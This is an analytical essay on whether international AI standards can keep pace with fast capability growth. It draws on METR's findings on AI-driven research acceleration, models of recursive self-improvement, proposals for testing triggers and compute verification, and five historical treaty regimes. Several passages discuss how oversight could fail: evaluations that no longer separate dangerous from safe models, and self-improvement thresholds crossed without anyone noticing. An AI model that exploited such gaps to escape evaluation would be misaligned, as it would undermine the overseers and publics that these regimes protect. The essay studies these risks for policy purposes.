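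Some of the errors are minor. In March, METR corrected a modelling problem that had inflated recent horizons, which lowered them by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% reduction is little more than five weeks of progress. The choice of tasks matters more. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut problems that a computer can mark. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which the horizon on real work is far shorter. At OpenAI, the horizon at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

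His argument is persuasive about most office work and about when AI will transform the economy, but it is less reassuring about dangerous capabilities. Hacking is close to the kind of task on which progress is fastest, because a program can check automatically whether an attack on a computer system worked. A standard for cyber risk probably has to keep pace with the benchmarks, whereas one for AI in hospitals may have much longer.

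Progress looks steadier on Epoch AI's index, where it seems to have sped up once and then continued at a roughly constant rate. The best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and has since climbed by 14 or 15 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, which is close to the same rate. But the index covers only models that companies have released, and the strongest evidence of a further acceleration comes from unreleased models.

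### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

A sudden jump would most plausibly come from AI systems that improve their successors. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as capability progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training compute. Automating research does not guarantee this acceleration, since each new idea may be harder to find than the last.

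Under the paper's condition, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is how much faster methods improve when research effort increases, estimated at about 1. The second is how much capability rises as methods improve, estimated at about 6.5 on the paper's scale. The third is how much each additional point on Epoch's index increases research effort. Because the first two multiply to about 6.5, the third must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

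They then estimate its actual value. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Even a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate, works out at 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. They conclude that AI research was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, although the return was rising.

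Anthropic's public report in August was similarly cautious. It said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version was less definite, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

METR then spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) overtakes the August statement. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic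 using AI to speed up its own development?*

Much of this is visible only from inside Anthropic, which completed three unreleased models between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi argues that these models make it untenable to read the record as a single step up at Claude Mythos, though he concedes that someone who saw only the public models could read it that way.

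METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations that the 80% figure is very uncertain, that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. The finding is the best available, but outsiders cannot check it, and it concerns only one company.

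A twofold speed-up is also not the same as self-sustaining acceleration. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated their own productivity gain at about twelvefold, close to the tenfold gain in the earlier calculation. But METR considers those polls very weak evidence, and the newer models presumably score higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which raises the required gain.

The Decoder describes a METR test that provides direct evidence on the other side. The test was based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR very roughly estimates the cost of each further 1% gain at $2,500. Six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000, made only small contributions. However, they started from a highly optimised program with no easy gains left.

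Bottlenecks may also make an acceleration brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole about 1.8 times as efficient, and no improvement to that process alone can more than double the efficiency of training. A research note for METR (2026), written by two of the paper's authors, concludes that the evidence for such bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that a long, rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

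### Why the start of a jump may be hard to see

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows how a plateau could hide the beginning of a jump. He defines R as the ratio of the extra research productivity that a gain in capability brings to how much harder that gain makes the next one. If R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in later models, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away.

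Crossing that threshold causes no visible break in the pace of progress. Suppose improvements take six months to feed into a new model, and the effect of a gain would fade at a rate of 1 a year without this feedback. The effect of a small gain then takes nearly eleven years to double if R is 1.1, and 1.3 years if R is 2. A laboratory could therefore be past the threshold while its progress still looked ordinary. Fast progress also does not prove that a laboratory has crossed it.

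In Burtsev's model, gains cannot multiply by more than a factor of R in each development cycle, however much a laboratory spends, so a minimum period between generations of models would cap the speed of a jump. The model also allows a group of laboratories to pass the threshold together when none has done so alone. If each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own work and receives another 0.4 from its rival's, the combined figure is 1.1. Inspectors who examined each laboratory separately could miss that the two had passed the threshold together.

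### Whether standards can keep up

One reply is that a standard need not contain numbers. A rule that developers must test every model before release and report serious incidents applies equally to systems with horizons of one hour and one month. Roberts and Ziosi favour process standards of this kind for the traditional bodies. Some of their interviewees also thought it better to certify organisations than models, because a model may change so soon after certification that the certificate is no longer useful.

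This works for the duty to test but not for the test itself. A developer can comply with a testing rule by using a test that every new model passes easily, or one that can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. METR's task suite reached that point in about fourteen weeks. A process standard for frontier systems therefore needs a rule for models that no existing test can measure, and the safe rule is to treat them as having failed.

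Committees can also revise a standard continuously. To keep its figures within a factor of two, they must update it once every doubling time, which is seven months, four months or, at METR's fastest estimate, about three months. ISO and IEC allow outside organisations to submit a finished specification for approval, but Roberts and Ziosi consider even this route slow compared with the pace of AI, and it brings lighter scrutiny and a greater risk of capture by companies. Efforts to include a wider range of participants have slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened points that committees had nearly settled.

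A more practical design would keep the duties in the formal standard and let a technical body, such as an AI safety institute, maintain the list of tests, so the committee would not have to vote on each change. States would instead have to negotiate who controls that body, which would probably be hard, but they would have to do it only once.

A trigger can also be tied to capability gains. For example, a standard might require a full evaluation whenever a developer trains a model that scores 3.5 points above the last one examined. If scores rise 14 points a year, that means an evaluation every three months, and at 28 points a year, one about every six weeks. The rule can stay the same when the pace doubles, but the testers need twice the capacity. If each evaluation takes two months and they can do only one at a time, they keep up at the slower pace and fall steadily behind at the faster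 one. The trigger must also apply to training, because one that applied only to release would have missed all three of Anthropic's internal models.

Thresholds set on the speed of progress raise a different difficulty, because estimates of that speed are so imprecise that a developer and a well-informed reviewer could disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regime would need to specify in advance who decides such cases and which way to err.

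The most hopeful reply is that a visible jump in capability would frighten governments into agreement. In one of Hobbhahn and colleagues' scenarios, a financial firm's AI causes a stock market crash, and the outcry leads to strict vetting of advanced systems. They rate this somewhat unlikely. A commenter on their post objects that governments might just blame the state responsible and fix the specific weakness, and that new rules would probably cover deployment but not development.

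If horizons double every four months and governments need nine months to produce a text after becoming alarmed, they would be regulating systems with horizons nearly five times as long as those that alarmed them. On the sudden path, the jump would be three-quarters over. Governments also need evidence they can trust, and outsiders had only Anthropic's own account of its acceleration until the company gave METR access. Alarm does not guarantee agreement either. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, as The Indian Express notes.

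### Which standards survive a steep rise

| Type of standard | What goes out of date | Prospects in a steep rise |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | A few definitions | Good |
| Incident reporting and access for inspectors | Very little | Good, if developers report on unreleased models |
| Security of model weights | The level of protection needed | Fair, if the standard names the attackers to resist and not the tools to use |
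| Testing before release | The tests | Fair, if a technical body can replace them within months |
| Evaluation triggered by a gain over the last model tested | Very little | Fair, if testing capacity grows with the pace of progress |
| Fixed capability threshold | The threshold, which soon covers most developers | Poor |
| Fixed limit on training compute | The limit, as methods improve | Poor |

The rules most likely to last specify what developers must do when nobody knows how capable a system is. The strictest would forbid further training until adequate tests exist. Such a rule would hardly become outdated, but developers lose more by obeying it when progress is faster. If its rivals carry on, a developer that halts for six months falls behind by a factor of 1.8 in task length at the slower doubling rate and 2.8 at the faster one. The rule therefore depends more on enforcement when capability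 rises faster.

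## Past regimes tested against the three conditions

States have tried before to bind one another to common rules on powerful technologies. Five of these attempts differ in how far ahead the leader was, how much time there was and how many capable parties could have broken the rules. A capable party is a state or company able to make the technology.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The United States was the only nuclear power when it proposed international control of atomic energy in June 1946. It kept its monopoly until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. American estimates of the lead had varied widely. In 1944, two senior science officials advised that other countries could catch up within four years (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too crude and Soviet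 uranium too poor for the Soviet Union to catch up that quickly.

The proposal grew out of a report that a group including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department in March. The group thought inspections alone would not work. It wanted an international authority to own all uranium mines and carry out every dangerous activity itself. The authority's plants would be spread across several countries so that no state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, reduced the authority's role and added swift punishments that no state could veto. A survey of Soviet resources would come first, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

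The Soviet Union replied that all states should destroy their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and that the veto should stay. After six months of talks, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains.

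The order of the steps was a serious obstacle. Under Baruch's sequence, the United States could have learned where Soviet uranium and laboratories were, then quit the agreement and kept its bombs. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether other countries were building bombs. Two states with 100 bombs each can avoid this problem by destroying ten at a time, so that neither is ever more than ten behind. That was impossible in 1946, when only the United States had bombs and the Soviet Union had little to trade except its secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore list military parity among the changes that might have made a bargain possible, though they consider it a distant possibility.

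Even with parity, inspection would have remained a problem. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and Moscow saw that exposure as a grave danger.

The American offer was real but limited. Many officials valued the bomb because it offset the Soviet advantage in conventional forces, as the United States was rapidly demobilising while Soviet troops remained in Europe. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, also emphasises this concern. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but it placed the inspectors within the Security Council system, where he had a veto.

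It was the follower that rejected the leader's terms, although the plan's failure is often taken as evidence that a dominant power will not accept control. A developer that is far behind may likewise prefer to gamble on catching up. Zaidi and Dafoe also think that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. The case is consistent with the claim that a large lead prevents agreement, but it cannot show that the lead was decisive.

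### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

The naval powers of 1921 were much more evenly matched. Britain had the largest fleet, the United States had begun the biggest naval expansion in its history, and Japan was building quickly. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington that November by naming the ships each country should scrap. His figures, which Arms Control Wonk (2012) reproduces, came to 846,000 tons for the United States, 583,000 for Britain and 449,000 for Japan. The United States was best placed to win a race, yet it offered 45% of the total reduction, although many of the ships it would scrap were still under construction.

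The treaty limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The reference publisher EBSCO gives the limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan had wanted a higher ratio but accepted 60% of the American tonnage in return for a freeze on fortifying Pacific islands. The freeze would have made it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that the treaty would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. American code-breakers were reading Japanese cables and knew roughly what Tokyo would accept.

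The five powers negotiated the Washington Naval Treaty in under three months. They signed it on 6 February 1922 and deposited their ratifications on 17 August 1923 (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The treaty did not provide for inspections, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. Munson, a US naval officer, notes that American attachés in Tokyo relied heavily on open sources to follow the Japanese navy. Like the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the agreement mostly restricted activities that rivals could monitor without inspections.

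For the next five years the powers scrapped ships as they had promised. But the competition moved to smaller vessels, because the treaty allowed any number of ships of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*). A fixed limit on training compute would have the same weakness, since developers could still compete below the limit.

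The three largest naval powers met again in 1927, 1930 and 1935–36. These meetings are unusually useful to compare because the countries negotiated over similar ratios each time. The talks failed in 1927, succeeded in 1930 and failed for good in 1936. A history published by the U.S. Naval Institute attributes much of the difference to politics and economics. In 1927 the leaders did not commit their prestige to the talks, and the delegations misjudged what the others wanted. By 1930 the governments needed savings after the stock-market crash, and they sent senior civilians who could overrule their admirals. By the mid-1930s governments believed that spending on warships would help their economies recover, and Britain and the United States were confident that they would win a naval arms race.

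Japanese domestic politics changed as well. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how officers on the Naval General Staff fought naval limits. Prime Minister Hamaguchi got the new treaty approved in 1930 only with the emperor's help, and a gunman shot Hamaguchi six weeks later. Japan's navy later demanded parity with the American and British fleets. The government renounced the Washington treaty on 29 December 1934, according to EBSCO, and its delegates walked out of the London talks in January 1936.

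The Washington treaty came closer than the other regimes to meeting all the conditions. Few parties mattered, none was too far ahead for the others to catch, the most advanced ships took years to build, and the state with the greatest potential to pull ahead was willing to accept limits. The treaty still lasted only about fifteen years, partly because it ranked Japan permanently below its rivals, which became unacceptable once Japanese politics changed. An AI regime that fixed each country's share of computing power would be open to the same objection, unless members could renegotiate the shares before a dissatisfied member left.

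### The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968

Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the Baruch Plan's ideas on safeguards outlived it, but the regime that later used them had a different aim. By 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons, but the superpowers remained far ahead. In 1968 the United States had roughly 29,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 9,000, while the other three had a few hundred between them. Many industrial states, including West Germany, Sweden and Japan, could have built nuclear weapons.

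The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) fixed this division in law. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals. Every other state that joined promised never to acquire one and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, they received help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from the five to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. Ireland first raised the idea at the UN in 1958. The treaty was ready for signature ten years later and entered into force almost two years after that, about a quarter of a century after the first atomic test.

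President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. There were nine in 2025, a far better result, though nobody can say how many states would have built weapons without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Inspectors also missed a secret programme in Iraq, and its discovery after the 1991 Gulf War led the IAEA to seek wider inspection powers.

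Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) give the superpowers much of the credit for the success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty was central to both superpowers' foreign policy, and some historians argue that the United States gave non-proliferation the same priority as rebuilding Europe. Both superpowers protected states that complied and threatened states that did not. International norms also mattered, since few countries have built nuclear weapons even as doing so has become easier.

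The NPT shows that a regime can form around two parties with an enormous lead, on openly unequal terms. The United States and the Soviet Union were willing to join because the treaty protected their position and did not limit their own arsenals. The Soviet stockpile kept growing for almost two decades afterward, to about 40,000 warheads. The NPT is therefore strong evidence that leaders can restrain followers, but weak evidence that a standards regime can restrain the leaders.

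### Civil aviation under the Chicago Convention

Delegates from more than fifty states met in Chicago in November 1944 to agree on rules for civil aviation after the war. The United States had by far the largest fleet of transport aircraft, partly because its factories had built most of the Allies' transports while British factories concentrated on combat planes. The United States wanted its airlines to be free to compete on international routes, but Britain feared they would take most of the traffic and wanted an international body to allocate it.

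The delegates did not resolve the dispute over air routes, and Britain and the United States settled their own routes in a separate agreement in 1946. But on 7 December 1944, after only five weeks of talks, 52 states signed a convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and gave it the task of writing technical standards. The convention came into force in April 1947. The Soviet Union, which had stayed away from the conference, did not join until 1970.

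Much of aviation is a coordination problem. A pilot who crosses a border needs to understand the controllers and use the same signals and procedures, so states gained little by setting different rules. Safety oversight is different because training inspectors and grounding unsafe aircraft cost money. The Chicago Convention let a state depart from a standard if it notified ICAO, and for decades no one systematically checked whether governments supervised their airlines properly.

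Pressure from the United States eventually led ICAO to audit countries' compliance with its standards. A Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in January 1990, which drew attention to how little American regulators knew about oversight abroad. In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration began to assess whether foreign governments met ICAO's standards. Airlines from a country that fails cannot start new services to the United States. Mexico, for example, lost its top rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023. ICAO began its own voluntary audits in 1996 and compulsory ones in 1999, more than half a century after the convention.

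Aviation is the most encouraging precedent for certifying jurisdictions, because a leading state used access to its market to enforce standards that an international body had written. But aviation had advantages that frontier AI may lack. A crash kills the airline's own customers and destroys its aircraft, so the airline bears much of the harm. An airline that wants to fly to New York must also follow American rules, whereas a state laboratory building AI for its own armed forces needs no customers in the United States. Aviation could tolerate a long wait for enforcement because aircraft designs changed slowly and most governments had their own reasons to prevent crashes.

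### The Montreal Protocol of 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists published this theory in 1974. A modest number of chemical companies, mostly in the United States, western Europe and Japan, made most of the world's supply. The largest, the American company DuPont, accounted for about a quarter of production.

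States agreed in Vienna in March 1985 to cooperate on research on the ozone layer. Two months later British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. The original text required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

Three features made the agreement easier to accept:

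- It could enter into force only once at least eleven parties with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country would bear the cost almost alone.
- Members would ban imports of CFCs from countries that stayed out, which reduced the benefit of refusing to join.
- Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for substitutes.

The United States was willing to lead because it expected to gain even if others did little. A 1988 government estimate, discussed in Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), put the cost of the cuts to the United States at $21 billion and the benefit at about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. In terms of the earlier game, restraint was the better choice whatever others did. The interests of DuPont, the leading company, also changed. It had said in 1986 that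 it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation made the investment worthwhile, and a worldwide limit would create a market for them.

Under the Montreal Protocol, states report their own production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, and scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The check worked, but it took about six years to expose the breach, a delay that was tolerable only because ozone loss is gradual. A similar delay in AI would span many generations of models.

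The protocol also shows how a regime can keep its rules current. Members can tighten existing cuts by a qualified majority, and the change binds all of them without new ratification. Panels of scientists and engineers reported regularly on the damage and which substitutes worked. By 1992 the members had replaced the original 50% cut with a complete phase-out in industrial countries by 1996. Every UN member state eventually joined, and the ozone layer is recovering.

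### The cases side by side

| Case | Who led, and by how much | Was the leader willing? | Time taken | Capable parties | How others checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | United States, sole nuclear power and three years ahead | Only on terms that kept its bombs until the end | Six months of talks | One with bombs, one close behind | Inspection and international ownership, never set up | Failed |
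| Washington Naval Treaty | United States and Britain level, Japan allowed 60% of their tonnage | Yes | 3 months to sign, 18 more to take force | Five, of which three mattered most | No inspection, but ships were visible | Held at first, abandoned by 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States and Soviet Union, far ahead of three others | Yes, since it left their arsenals alone | 10 years to sign, nearly 2 more to take force | Five with weapons, many more able to build them | IAEA inspection of states without weapons | Largely held |
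| Chicago Convention | United States, with by far the largest transport fleet | Yes on safety, though it failed to agree on routes | 5 weeks to sign, 28 months to take force, 45 more years until US audits | Few aircraft makers, but 52 signatories | Self-reporting, then US and ICAO audits | Held and grew stricter |
| Montreal Protocol | United States, home of a company with a quarter of production | Yes | 30 months from Vienna to signing, 15 more to take force | A modest number of producers | National reports and air measurements | Held and grew stricter |

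Regimes formed in nuclear weapons, aviation and, to a lesser degree, CFCs even though the leader was far ahead. In each case the leader was willing, as hegemonic stability theory would predict. But none of these regimes required the leader to give up what put it ahead. The superpowers kept their weapons, US airlines kept their aircraft, and DuPont could sell substitutes. By contrast, the Baruch Plan would have required the United States to give up the bomb, which it insisted on doing last.

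These cases suggest that the first condition should depend less on the size of the lead than on whether the rules would take it away. A leading AI developer might accept incident reporting, security standards and tests that it already runs, because it would stay ahead. A limit on training that let rivals catch up would be more like the Baruch Plan. The Washington treaty is the main exception, since the United States gave up a fleet that could have made it dominant. But Congress was reluctant to pay for that fleet, so the prospective lead was worth less to the United States than the tonnage suggests.

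Similar capability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a regime to last. The naval powers were the most evenly matched, and their regime collapsed, while the NPT and the Chicago Convention have lasted despite very unequal parties. Parity might have helped in 1946 by giving both sides comparable things to trade, but this is speculation.

The evidence on time is less clear. The Chicago Convention took five weeks to negotiate and the NPT took ten years, and both regimes survived. In all the durable regimes, a breach took a long time to become decisive, so the other parties had time to respond. One more factory making refrigerators with CFCs did little harm in a year, and a tenth nuclear power would not have overturned the balance between the superpowers. This fits the condition that capability should rise gradually better than the condition that many years should remain.

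### Which precedent suits AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort regimes by who enforces them (professional bodies, national governments or international organisations) and by whether they control a technology's development, spread or use. They find nationally enforced standards promising for controlling use. Regulators write detailed rules, give them legal force at home and gradually align them with those of like-minded countries, as central banks did with capital requirements for banks. If a country doesn't protect its citizens' privacy, those citizens suffer most of the harm.

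These standards weaken when states compete by loosening their rules, a danger Cihon also sees. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare national restrictions outside a worldwide framework to hoping that unilateral disarmament will bring peace. National rules are also hard to enforce against secretive defence establishments, and some exempt national security. They find it telling that Europe, which pioneered the model, trails in AI and has less of a lead to lose. They think tying market access to standards, as in aviation, holds great promise for civilian AI but would not stop a military race.

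For technologies of military importance, the paper concludes that only one multilateral option, which it calls NPT+, has strong precedent. Under NPT+, a small club of states keeps the technology and stops others from acquiring it, the members agree on norms for using it, and the excluded states receive some of the economic benefits. For AI, those benefits could include access to advanced models through an interface.

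They give several reasons why non-proliferation regimes are easier to create. Powerful states support them because they preserve the existing ranking. Some need little consent, since a country that controls an essential input can restrict exports on its own. A violation also changes the balance of power less, because the tenth state to get a weapon matters less than the first. And tracking goods that cross a border is less intrusive than inspecting what a rival does at home. Non-proliferation still needs constant effort because excluded states resent it, exporters want to sell to those states, and members overlook violations by their friends. After the Cold War, for instance, Western states replaced their strict system of export controls with the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement.

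By contrast, Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. States banned biological weapons in 1972, but these had limited military use, nuclear weapons were a better substitute, and the Soviet Union violated the ban anyway. The United States agreed to limit missile defences that same year, when they barely worked, and withdrew from the agreement once they looked more viable.

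The claim is persuasive, but its wording makes it hard to refute. Whenever major powers have accepted a limit, a sceptic can usually find a substitute or argue that the weapon was not very useful. The Washington treaty is the hardest case for the claim. Five great powers limited the ships at the centre of their fleets, although they could turn to cruisers, submarines and aircraft, and they agreed to no verification. The appendix to the 2024 study also lists the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which provided for inspections, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an intrusive verification regime. Both covered weapons that had substitutes, so they don't contradict the narrow claim, but they show that major powers will sometimes admit inspectors.

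### Where the nuclear analogy may break

The argument for NPT+ depends on risk levelling off among its members. Once the superpowers could each retaliate after a first strike, another warhead added little, which made it easier to agree on limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not know whether AI will reach such a plateau. It might, if developers learned to align a class of highly capable systems and gained little by going beyond it. If each advance still gave an advantage, members would keep taking risks to compete with one another, and excluding everyone else would not make AI safe. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau in AI's strategic value.

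Emery-Xu and colleagues identify other differences:

- Only specialists handle nuclear material, but billions of people may use AI on ordinary devices.
- If whole economies depend on the chips that train advanced AI, refusing to sell them will be very costly to the excluded countries.
- The computing power needed for a given result falls every year, so evasion becomes easier.
- Cyber weapons depend on secrecy, and an inspector who lists them may make them useless.
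- A single breach might give the violator enough power to prevent any retaliation.

Two features of AI make it easier to control: private companies, which are easier to bind than states, do most of the work, and the supply chain for advanced chips is very narrow. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each controlled nuclear item that also has civilian uses has between 6 and 59 worldwide. Belfield concedes that this advantage would shrink if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

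The 2024 study also suggests that parity may help states agree on limits but make those limits harder to keep. Verified limits would be easiest to agree on before one country pulls far ahead, because a leader would want a very large concession to give up its lead. But once in force, limits could hold several competitors just short of a major advance, where each would be tempted to cheat. A widening lead might instead calm the race by convincing the others that they cannot win.

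### How much five cases can prove

There are too few cases to cover every combination of the three conditions, since there would be eight combinations even if each condition were simply present or absent. The cases are also not independent, because the states that negotiated the NPT knew why the Baruch Plan had failed. The selection is biased towards famous cases, as people more readily remember regimes that formed or failed dramatically than those that nobody tried to create. A list of signed treaties would have the same bias, because it leaves out every technology on which negotiations never began.

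The choice of episode can change the result for a single technology. Civil aviation looks like a success if one starts with the Chicago Convention, but less so if one includes the campaigns between 1920 and 1945 to put aviation under international control for fear of bombing. Zaidi and Dafoe consider those campaigns the next best analogy to the control of atomic energy. States adopted the rules that made flying safer but kept their air forces.

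## Whether policy can bring the conditions about

The negotiators of the 1922 naval treaty partly created the parity it needed, because the American offer to scrap unfinished battleships stopped the United States from pulling ahead. Governments can influence the conditions in AI too. The size of the lead depends partly on who can buy advanced chips. The time available depends partly on how much computing power developers put into research, and the number of capable developers depends partly on what the leaders publish or sell. But the most direct way to gain time is an agreement to slow down, which requires inspectors, agreed measurements and some confidence in rivals, and these are largely the things a standards regime needs time to build.

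### Whether a slowdown can sustain itself

In the repeated game, a developer that sees a 50% chance each year of the race ending does slightly better by breaking a rule (5.9) than by keeping it (5.7). That calculation assumes that the developers' choices don't affect the pace of the race. If restraint instead lowers the yearly chance to 10% while both developers practise it, and a breach returns it to 50%, the weight on the next year under restraint is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Keeping the rule is then worth 3/(1 − 0.855), or about 20.7, while breaking it is still worth 5.9. A developer would break the rule only if the temptation T were nearly 20, four times its value in the original example.

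An agreement to slow down can therefore create the long future that makes it worth keeping, so the circularity mainly makes the agreement hard to start. A developer that expects its rival to race will still race, and whoever slows down first must do so without knowing whether the other will follow. The calculation also assumes that each side detects a breach within a year. A developer convinced that winning would end the contest permanently might well value a head start at more than 20.

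### Proposals to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies on the pace of progress, then cooperation between countries. Starting with evaluators makes sense, because a company can admit them without waiting for others, and their findings could later help rivals check one another. But Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and evaluators do not slow development. ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares while METR was finding that the company's research had roughly doubled in speed. Amodei may sincerely think it pointless to slow down alone, but rivals have not yet seen any company slow down first.

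Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, has a more ambitious proposal. 80000_Hours (2026), in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, summarises his case for "Plan A", under which the United States and China strike a verified deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. The plan has four principles:

- Developers may not let automated AI research set off a rapid jump in capability.
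- Research data centres publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while those serving customers stay private.
- Other companies and countries catch up with the leaders.
- If the deal breaks down, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began.

Each country would regulate its own companies, as in Trager and colleagues' scheme, and everybody could check what the others were doing.

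Plan A would produce all of the conditions together. The ban would give institutions time and keep the rise gradual. Kokotajlo expects parity to follow, since followers can catch up with a leader that neither races ahead nor keeps secrets. The leader may refuse because full publication would take away its lead, and past leaders seldom accepted rules that did that. Kokotajlo replies that AI endangers its owner far more than nuclear weapons do, because a government has little reason to fear that its own warheads will turn on it. A leader that shared this view would expect a poor outcome without a deal and might give up its lead to get a deal. He also cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case of a leading power restraining itself, but that treaty let the superpowers keep their arsenals.

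The fourth principle addresses the risk that a failed slowdown could be worse than none. Chips would accumulate during the slow years. If the deal then collapsed, developers might resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and capability would rise more steeply than if they had never paused. Plan A would therefore give each side a switch to disable the other's new data centres, or place those centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed. In the example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. The deal would then depend on mutual vulnerability instead of trust, which governments may find no more acceptable. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it happens.

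Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. This would make it less risky for the United States to go first, but only up to a point. A follower seven months behind still has seven months of American results to learn from after the leader stops. It would probably slow down most as it drew level, so its dependence on American work does more to stop it from overtaking the leader than from catching up.

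### Verification of computing use

Rivals need less trust if each can see how the other uses its computers. According to 80000_Hours, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. The initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Inspectors would need to tell whether a computer is training a model or serving customers. Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop equipment that restricts existing data centres to serving customers, as well as audits that protect privacy. A simpler interim rule might require companies to use no more than 20% of their computing power for research and the rest for customers.

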